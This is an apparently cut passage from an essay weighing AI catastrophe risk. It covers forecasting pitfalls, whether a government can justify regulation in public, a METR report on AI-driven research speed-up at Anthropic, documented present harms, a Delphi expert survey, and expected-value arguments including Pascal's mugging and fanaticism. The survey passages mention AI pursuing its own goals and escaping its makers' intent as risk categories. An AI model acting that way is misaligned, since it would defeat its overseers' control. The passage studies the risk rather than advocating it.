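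Forecasts with many steps can go wrong in the other direction. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, roughly the result of multiplying six 50% hurdles together. Silver later accepted that this was far too low. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was to treat the hurdles as independent, when a candidate who clears one is more likely to clear the next. People often estimate AI risk in the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, and even small errors build up. Someone who doubles the correct probability at each of five steps ends up with an estimate 32 times too high.

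Silver's mistake made his estimate too low and Ed's made his too high, so titotal's examples are better evidence that the estimates are unreliable than that they are inflated.

### Reasons a government can defend in public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Because governments can force people to bear burdens, a government that uses a probability to justify a restriction must be able to explain that probability to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Published odds for the Kentucky Derby need no such explanation because readers are free to ignore them. Their example is a limit on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and users who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger that nobody has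 been able to demonstrate.

The requirement is strictest for costly policies whose burden falls on a few people. It does not prevent laws about current AI harms, such as deepfakes or job losses, as the law journal Jotwell points out.

This is a principle of political philosophy, and a person can agree with everything above about reference classes and still reject it. Its defenders also face the problem that, if powerful AI is dangerous, the companies building it are exposing people to a risk they never agreed to. A government that lets them continue is relying on the belief that the danger is small, and reasonable people reject that belief too.

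The November 2026 evidence shows how hard the requirement is to meet. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so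 increase the danger.

A government that slowed AI development on these grounds would be asking citizens to make sacrifices for reasons they could not read. Congress could partly remedy this by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz urges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Elected representatives could then examine the evidence, though the public would still have to take their word for it. Someone could also publish this evidence, but disclosure cannot provide a reference class for extinction, because none exists.

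### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own expectations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. The word "normal" has misled some readers, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

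Their argument depends on separating what AI can do from what people use it for. *Invention* produces a new method, *innovation* turns it into a product, and *diffusion* is people adopting the product and changing how they work. In slides the World Bank published on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of large language models, which led to AI code editors, which individuals then began using to make simple apps.

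The stages move at different speeds. Companies can release new models every few months, but in fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind ability, because organisations and regulators change slowly. Suppose an AI does better than most doctors on a test of reading X-rays. Before it improves anyone's health, hospitals have to buy it and connect it to their records, regulators have to approve it, and doctors have to learn when to overrule it. The test score measures the invention but is little help in predicting how soon these later steps will happen.

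They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and to rely mainly on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Repairing security holes in hospital software faster, for example, would help against criminals today and against hostile AI if it ever arrives. Governments can take such measures without settling the probability of a catastrophe. In the 2024 essay, they had already asked for policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

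The slow spread of AI through hospitals is weaker evidence about the route to superintelligence that the AI Futures Project describes, in which AI does research inside the company that built it. The company can use its newest model to develop the next one without approval from a hospital or regulator, which removes much of the usual delay. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he thought people should take that possibility seriously.

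Narayanan does not think it has happened yet. In a note about Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research, he argued that people were inferring too much. A company can delegate tasks to AI without automating its whole research process, and it can automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress would still not amount to recursive self-improvement, let alone an intelligence explosion. He compared this to software engineering, where a year earlier many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have now reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, which would limit the pace of progress and help them stay in control.

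Narayanan's note and his October appearance on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) both came before METR's report, the latter by about a month, so neither responds to it. The report still challenges one of his distinctions, because if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, delegating tasks has already led to faster progress of some kind. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, the ones Narayanan expects AI to take over, so it doesn't show that AI can do the rest.

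In the same note, Narayanan recommends that regulation target fully autonomous AI self-improvement, where he thinks human control could fail, rather than computing power or superintelligence. In 2024 he and Kapoor had told governments to reject restrictions on AI development. A rule against this one process would be much narrower than the restrictions they had in mind, and inspectors could perhaps check for it without anyone estimating the chance of extinction. But it would still restrict development because of a harm that has never occurred.

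### What numbers add

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, responded to the 2024 essay by arguing that giving numbers makes people accountable. Readers can check a stated probability, but they can never quite show that a writer who called a risk "negligible" was wrong. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, readers have reason to discount their view that AI is mostly hype.

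Hickman's best example is a Metaculus question, posed in December 2021, about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for political events. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, provided the milestones are meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as defined by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought the definition far too narrow to matter for policy.

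Forecasters' records on milestones can show whose estimates of AI's arrival deserve trust, but they are much less useful for judging who is right about the chance of catastrophe once it arrives.

Numbers also make contradictions visible. Hickman describes someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand if that attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because the chance of the attack followed by an existential catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total risk. Hickman doesn't mention the error, but it supports the case for numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

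### Does uncertainty favour doing nothing?

A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They answer a related worry, that forecasters might be underestimating the risk, by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That determines who has to give reasons first, but it doesn't support their own claim that restrictions would probably make things worse, which is a judgement about the same unmeasured risk.

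They also find it hard to avoid numbers. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist for putting the chance of doom at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for them to be comfortable calling it optimism, which puts their limit at around 0.015%. They could not have made this comparison without some idea of which risks are high and which are low, though they don't present the figure as their own estimate of the risk.

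Governments are in the same position whenever they accept or reject a safeguard. Suppose one costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 200 units. On expected value, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. A government that compares expected costs and benefits and turns the safeguard down is acting as if the chance is below 0.5%, even if it has never discussed a probability. If the safeguard would work only half the time, the threshold rises to 1%.

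The table applies this to three safeguards that each cost 1 unit, using estimates from the 2022 tournament as sample chances.

| Loss averted | Break-even chance | Expected benefit at 0.38% | Expected benefit at 3% | Expected benefit at 12% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.76 | 6 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 38 | 300 | 1,200 |

The first safeguard is not worth its cost at any of the three probabilities, and the last is worth its cost at all three. The answer depends on whose estimate is right only for the middle one. A government can therefore often decide with only a wide range of estimates. To reject the last safeguard, it would need a much lower estimate, such as one in a million, and anyone offering that estimate would have no better reference class than anyone else.

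The calculation assumes that the safeguard works and has no serious side effects. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify them. Another comment under their essay contrasts AI with an asteroid, where the risk if nobody acts is fairly clear. Companies already try to make their AI controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what "no action" would mean for AI, or how much a particular law would change the risk.

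Their own test for good policy is also flawed, because it requires a policy to be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The middle safeguard fails because the government loses 1 unit if there is no risk, and it would fail even if the true chance were 12%. By the same test, nobody should buy fire insurance. The test suits measures with other benefits, such as better software security, but it rules out measures that only protect against the risk.

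The objections to precise figures are strong. Nobody has a good reason to prefer 3% to 1%, and rewording a question can change the answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands. These objections are weaker against a range, particularly when the threshold for action lies well outside it. A range is also easier to defend in public. A government buying the middle safeguard would only have to argue that the chance is above 0.5%, and it could cite evidence people can inspect, such as the published reports on the Hugging Face attack. The threshold for a ban on open models, which would cost far more, might fall where informed people disagree, and the government would then need some other rule for choosing.

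## The case for putting documented and immediate harms first

A government can act on harms that have already happened even if it cannot agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe, and some people think it should deal with those harms first. They offer three independent arguments. The first is that present harms are certain and fall on identifiable people. The second is that officials can measure these harms, so they can check whether the money they spend is helping. The third is that talk of superintelligence benefits the companies that build AI by making their products look powerful.

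The best-known statements of this view date from 2023 and were responses to two public appeals. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months on training any AI more powerful than GPT-4. In May, a group of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

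### Harm to people who exist now

The March letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and the paper's authors objected within days. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute one of them had founded, called the harms of AI "real and present" and traced them to "the acts of people and corporations". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but complained that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. Margaret Mitchell, another of the authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

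This argument relies heavily on the fact that people and corporations are responsible for these harms. When a lender's software unfairly turns down a qualified applicant, the lender has wronged that person, since it chose the software, profits from it and could switch it off. On many moral views, the duty to stop wronging someone is stricter than the duty to make a future accident less likely. On those views, a government cannot leave the applicant without redress just because the money might do more good elsewhere.

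People still hold this position. An anonymous expert cited in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) said in late 2025 that biased AI already influences court decisions, organ allocation and medical triage, and that cheap voice clones make fraud much harder to detect. The expert put these among the top concerns because they need no speculative breakthrough.

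The argument works best against someone who cares mainly about people in the distant future. It works less well against a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2028, because nearly everyone superintelligence might kill is already alive and as real as the rejected loan applicant. The remaining difference is how certain the harm is, since the applicant has certainly suffered and these people may never suffer.

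### Results that someone can check

Suppose a government pays for a unit that helps banks catch cloned voices. It can compare losses before and after, close the unit if nothing changes, and keep correcting its mistakes over ten years. A foundation that pays for research into the goals of a future superintelligence may never learn whether the research helped, so it may repeat its mistakes without knowing.

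Some of the harms covered by the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) are already under way. Experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies helped guide this scientific assessment, which reviews evidence published before December 2025.

| Harm | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Sexual images without consent | In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated such images of them |
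| Fraud | Executives have sent millions to impostors; in one study, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated groups use AI in their operations; in one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing |

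Only the 2.2%, about 350 of the people surveyed, comes close to a count of victims. The 80% and the 77% show what AI can do in a test, and can't be used to work out how many people have been robbed or hacked. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic data on how common and how serious AI-enabled crimes are remain limited, partly because victims are too embarrassed to report them. *No need to wait for the future*, a 2023 Oxford Internet Institute essay, argues that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI affects today. But it cannot give the true size of AI's environmental impact because the necessary data are not public.

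Present harms are easier to measure than harms from superintelligence, which have not happened and so have no victims to survey. Governments have mostly not measured present harms, but they could, for instance by paying for regular surveys of victims or requiring banks to report fraud that involves AI.

Testing a remedy can show whether it works well enough to rely on. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised participants' accuracy at spotting them from 10.7% to 21.6%, so people still failed almost four times in five. A government relying on labels would now know to try something else.

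### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made the third argument. It said that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build and control it, and that this helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. It also objected that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

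Two years later, El Louadi (2025) took this further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, drawing on Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry. He argues that the largest firms escape competition and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians against a future superintelligence, and that the public meanwhile comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

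An executive can sincerely fear superintelligence and still profit when investors conclude that the company's product must be very powerful. But *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that if the people who signed the May statement sincerely believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. An executive could answer that stopping alone would only leave the field to less careful rivals. That answer is very convenient for the executive, but it might be true.

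A speaker's motives are a reason to check their claims, but they do not show whether AI is dangerous. Checking matters a good deal for the forecasts of November 2026, which relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic. Motives are a much weaker reason to doubt the AI Futures Project's call to slow development, which would cost the companies a great deal of money. Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a separate question that depends on evidence about attention and budgets, not on who profits.

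### When the rival is not AI at all

A technology ministry might choose between addressing deepfakes and superintelligence, but a foundation or a treasury can also fund work on other problems, such as malaria. In 2023, the fast.ai essay compared the risk of extinction from AI with threats outside AI. It pointed out that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. It said a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as these threats.

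The arguments from certainty and measurement are much stronger for some of these causes than for others, and strongest for poverty and disease. Children are dying now of illnesses that doctors know how to prevent, and researchers can run trials to see which programmes save the most lives for the money. In the classic success, against smallpox, health workers tracked outbreaks, vaccinated people near each one, and could tell from the number of new cases whether the method was working. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

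Climate change also fits fairly well, since scientists can measure both emissions and warming, although much of the worst damage is decades away and estimates of it depend on models. Pandemics are irregular, but enough have occurred to estimate roughly how often to expect one.

Nuclear war hardly fits the category of documented and immediate harms. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so there is no record from which to estimate how often it happens. If a hotline between two capitals prevents a war, nobody can confirm that it did. People take the risk seriously because the weapons exist and physicists know what they do. That is a much firmer basis for concern than anyone has for superintelligence, but it isn't a measured result. Someone who wants governments to fund efforts to prevent nuclear war already accepts that some work is worth funding even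 when nobody can check whether it succeeded.

On the measurement argument, money should go where people can best verify the results. A general-purpose foundation should then probably spend little on AI bias or deepfakes either, because the evidence on cost per life saved is much better for bed nets and vaccines. Critics of AI companies who want to keep AI harms near the top of the list need the other argument, that somebody is wronging the victims and has a duty to stop.

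### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, questions the motives of AI companies and argues that the historical record should make people less worried about superintelligence. He disputes the idea, which goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, that recursive self-improvement would set off an intelligence explosion.

His premise is that, sixty years later, nobody has observed sustained recursive self-improvement, an AI with autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that engineers could not correct. He writes, "No architecture has ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement." He concludes that this long absence, alongside massive present harms, calls for a *Bayesian update*, meaning that people should revise their beliefs in light of the evidence and become more sceptical about a near-term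 existential catastrophe. He does not claim that such a catastrophe is impossible.

Most of the sixty years without self-improving AI are very weak evidence against the believers, because a year without it is evidence against them only if they expected it that year. In 1985 no computer could do AI research, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected no self-improvement. The informative period began in the last few years, once AI could write useful code.

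El Louadi supports the premise with two charts, and both have problems. One shows AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated the predicted improvement from the growth in computing power, using a known *scaling law* (a formula that links a model's errors to the computing power used to train it), instead of plotting measured performance. The formula would produce a smooth line whether or not AI had begun to improve itself.

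In the other chart, annual spending on research and development rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, falls from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns. But scores cannot exceed 100%, and the best models were already close to that, so the gains had to shrink even if the models were improving as fast as ever. He also quotes a review of self-improvement claims by "McKenzie et al. (2025)", which is missing from his list of references.

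Later events matter more than these flaws. Read strictly, the premise has held up in 2026, because the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic was over a short period and on well-specified tasks, which falls well short of "sustained, open-ended, autonomous". El Louadi also made a stronger claim, that performance gains depend entirely on how much money and computing power people put in. If METR is right, that claim is now false, because AI's own work accounts for part of the gain.

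El Louadi's account of misalignment has held up less well. He wrote, without citing a source, that measured rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude year after year. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He did warn that his data ended in 2025 and could not rule out a later acceleration. Sceptics can no longer cite a lack of acceleration, though they can still say that no AI has improved itself without people.

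El Louadi sorts risks into "observable" and "speculative". The first observable risk he lists is job loss, and he gives its current impact as more than 300 million jobs at risk. That figure is a forecast, because people still hold those jobs. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment. So some of the harms that people describe as already here are partly predictions too.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

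There would be less to argue about if present harms were also the largest. Saeri and colleagues give some evidence on whether they are. They asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk on one scale. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing how the others answered and why. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

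Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Severe" covered up to a million deaths, or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm to society, such as a global collapse of democracy.

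The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity, and for AI that pursues its own goals.

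| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |

The 17% is inferred from the 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. It is higher than the figure for false information, yet AI with its own goals did not make the top five. The ranking used average severity, which counts moderate harm as well as catastrophe, and the experts probably thought false information was more likely to do at least some damage. The top five are also nearly tied, with averages between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little.

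The ranking only weakly supports the case for putting present harms first. False information is a familiar problem, and people already use AI in cyberattacks. But discrimination and toxic content, which people have documented for years, are missing from the top five. The experts gave high ranks to things that might go badly wrong by 2030, and "dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm by an AI that no longer does what its makers intended. However, nothing in the top five requires superintelligence. A criminal can use AI to attack a power grid, or a company can use it to gain control of a market, with systems well short of that level.

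The percentages also look more alarming than they are if a reader takes "catastrophic" to mean near-extinction. A loss of $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths, so a very bad cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and such people may worry more than other experts do.

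El Louadi rates the *tractability* of superintelligence misalignment, meaning how much people can do about it, as near zero. The Delphi experts, by contrast, expected pragmatic mitigations, meaning ordinary, affordable measures, to cut the chance of catastrophe from AI with its own goals roughly in half. But each expert had to imagine what those measures would be, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether any particular measure would work or what it would cost, which someone who wants checkable results needs to know.

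### Being certain is not the same as being largest

A few weeks after the Nature editorial appeared, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly objected to its call for people to stop discussing AI doomsday. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), they argue that influential actors should consider the consequences of being mistaken, and that the journal had failed to do so. If the editorial is wrong, society may lose far more than the money and attention it would lose by heeding mistaken warnings, and it would have no chance to correct the error.

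The certainty of a harm is a poor guide to its size, as Covid-19 shows. In the autumn of 2019 nobody had documented a death from it, so a government that ranked diseases by confirmed harm would have left it off the list. Within a year it had killed about a million people. Those who favour documented harms can fairly answer that earlier pandemics had given governments good reason to prepare, and that superintelligence has no such history. But they are then relying on an estimate of what might happen, and no longer requiring that a harm occur before it can come first.

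Their better reply is that unmeasured benefits are easy to imagine. Suppose a foundation can pay for a tested programme that helps 100 people. It also receives twenty untested proposals at the same price, each of which would actually help 50. The applicants are honest, but each has a one-in-ten chance of overestimating the benefit tenfold, at 500 people. The chance that at least one proposal contains this mistake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A foundation that picks the highest estimate will therefore usually fund a project half as good as the tested one, and it may never find out because nobody can count the people helped.

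The foundation could protect itself by discounting every untested claim. In this example, it should divide a promise of 500 by ten, and would then choose the tested programme. But to set the right discount, it has to know how much such proposals usually exaggerate, and nobody has the past results needed to estimate that for work on superintelligence. A tenfold discount might be far too small, or it might lead the foundation to reject the best project on the list.

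## The case that even a small chance of catastrophe is enough

A foundation that discounts every untested proposal may still want to fund work on superintelligence if humanity has enough to lose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this view in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). His argument assumes that people can slightly lower the chance of an existential catastrophe and that such a catastrophe would destroy a very large future.

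### The size of the future

Bostrom's cautious estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, which should stay habitable for about another billion years. If it supports a billion people at a time, and each lives for a century, then 10¹⁶ people are still to come, over a million for everyone alive today. Suppose an action lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in 100 million:

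**10¹⁶ future lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million expected lives**

For comparison, malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, according to *Our Top Charities*, a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell of the programmes it thinks save or improve the most lives per dollar. At that rate, if malaria ended today, it would take more than 160 years to save 100 million lives.

Bostrom also considers a future in which people spread through space and run minds on computers, with room for 10⁵² lives. In the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader tried to repeat his calculation for this future and couldn't make sense of it. Bostrom's inputs multiply to 10³⁰ expected lives, but he gives the result as 10²⁰, which is ten billion times smaller. His conclusion follows from either number. Supporters can call that robust, but it is also a little worrying, because if an error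 of this size doesn't change the conclusion, ordinary evidence about AI will hardly affect it.

Bostrom concluded from this reasoning that people who want to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule *maxipok*. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes it even for people who think the far future matters most, because many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value. If the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, improving it slightly might matter as much as slightly raising the chance that it happens.

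Other people reject the starting point because they think it is bad to kill someone but not bad to leave a possible person uncreated. For them, the 10¹⁶ lives count for little or nothing.

### Counting only people alive now

Those people can still use a version of the argument that leaves out future generations:

**cost per life = money spent ÷ (people alive × cut in extinction risk)**

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, it saves 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each. If it lowers the chance by only 0.001 points, each life saved costs about $12,000.

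GiveWell estimates that the money it directed to its four top programmes in 2022–2024 saved a life for every $3,500 spent on vitamin A supplements, $4,000 on medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 on payments to parents who have their babies vaccinated and $5,500 on malaria nets. Counting only people alive today, $1 billion spent on preventing extinction would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by 0.0022 to 0.0035 percentage points, depending on which programme it is compared with.

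| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 8.2 million | $120 |
| 0.01 points | 820,000 | $1,200 |
| 0.0035 points | 287,000 | $3,500, level with vitamin A |
| 0.0022 points | 180,000 | $5,500, level with malaria nets |
| 0.001 points | 82,000 | $12,000 |

*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reports that the philosopher Petra Kosonen thinks $1 billion for AI safety would plausibly cut extinction risk by at least one in 100,000, and describes her estimate as conservative. At that figure, used in the last row of the table, malaria nets save more than twice as many living people per dollar as AI safety work. If the true figure is ten times higher, AI safety work saves more than four times as many as the nets.

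Nobody can measure which is right. The foundation from earlier put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. If catastrophe means extinction, its $1 billion would have to remove about one part in 860 of that risk to match vitamin A, or one part in 1,350 to match nets. Both reductions are too small to detect, since a trial would need tens of millions of Earths in each group to detect even a larger drop, from 3% to 2.99%.

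The malaria figures are also estimates. GiveWell (2017) warns that they leave out some costs and benefits and include rough percentage adjustments for effects such as drug resistance. But they are based on many good studies of nets and preventive medicine.

The comparison also counts all lives equally. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who lose more years than the average person would in an extinction, so the AI work looks somewhat worse if we count years of life instead of lives. But the formula also leaves out the benefit of preventing a disaster that kills a billion people but not everyone. Adjusting for both might change the answer by a factor of about two, which is far less than the uncertainty about how much the work would reduce the risk.

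### Pascal's mugging

Critics of arguments like Bostrom's often use one of his own stories. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun has to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal wants to maximise expected happiness, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 expected happy days, compared with one for the money, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

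If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more. Some people worry that those who ask for money to prevent extinction are doing the same thing, using stakes so large that they win the argument however weak their evidence is.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, pointed out that early in the story Pascal gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would pay back 100 livres, but a much lower chance for 20,000. If Pascal's credence falls tenfold whenever the promise grows tenfold, a bigger promise never raises the offer's expected value.

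This is a good reason to keep the wallet, but it helps less against the argument about the future, because the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives depends on how long Earth will stay habitable, and no stranger can raise it to win an argument. Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story with a stranger in a pub who asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions affect it. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a chance of one in 10¹⁵ that the pint secures them is worth ten lives in expectation.

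Pascal's descendant could answer that buying the pint is just as likely to do harm, so the chances cancel. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, considers a similar answer for gambles on infinite value and thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances cancelled exactly in every case. A more practical answer is that the money would do more for the future if it went to people who study existential risks. The stranger then gets nothing, but the choice of where the money goes still depends on a minute chance.

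### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Philosophers call this way of choosing *fanaticism*. A fanatic holds that a gamble with any probability of winning above zero is better than any certain benefit, if the prize is large enough. Most people see this as a reason to reject any theory that implies it, but Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives are worse.

He starts with an uncomfortable case in which a donor can either spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly prevent one death, or give it to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. A donor who maximises expected value should choose the research even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

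This goes against Wilkinson's own intuition, but he distrusts intuitions about small chances. In one study, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are more relevant to AI than the positronium example is, since many estimates of AI risk are around 1% or higher.

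One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a series of small trades. Most people would choose a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives over saving one life for certain. They would presumably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more, and so on. If each trade lowers the chance by a millionth, then after about 13.8 million trades the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every trade was an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To stop the chain, a person has to say that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for losing a millionth of the remaining chance. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

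His next argument is harder to rebut. Suppose someone would not give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. If they would give up one certain life for such a chance, their preference flips when every number of lives in the choice is multiplied by 1,000, although the structure of the choice is the same. If they would not give up even the most trivial certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost equal probabilities such that saving billions of lives at the lower one is no better than curing a headache at the higher one.

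The strangest argument depends on uncertainty about ancient Egypt. It concerns a person who judges outcomes by all the happiness that ever exists, including past happiness, and who is very unsure how well the Egyptians lived. This person can either add a modest, certain benefit to the total or gamble on a small chance of an enormous one. The certain benefit raises the total to a given level only if it would otherwise fall just short, while a successful gamble can do so even if the total would have fallen far short. If the person is unsure enough about Egypt, the total is so unlikely to fall just short of any particular level that the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every level. It is then very hard to deny that the gamble is the better choice.

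So someone who rejects fanaticism has to let their judgment of whether the long shot is better than bed nets depend on what they don't know about Egypt. Suppose instead that the gap in their knowledge is about the Bronze Age cities of the Indus Valley, and that years of archaeology could fill it. Then, more oddly still, they must prefer the long shot until they do the research, even though they know they would prefer the certain benefit afterwards, whatever they learned.

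The argument works only for certain kinds of extreme uncertainty, and Wilkinson admits that a person may know enough about Egypt to rule those out. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the premises against other objections from the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

Even if he is right, fanaticism is an awkward argument for more AI safety funding. Barrett points out that it ranks any chance of infinite value above any certain finite good, and nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. A consistent fanatic might therefore fund positronium research instead of AI safety. People who want governments to prepare for superintelligence have a better case if they can make it without fanaticism.

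### Ignoring very small chances

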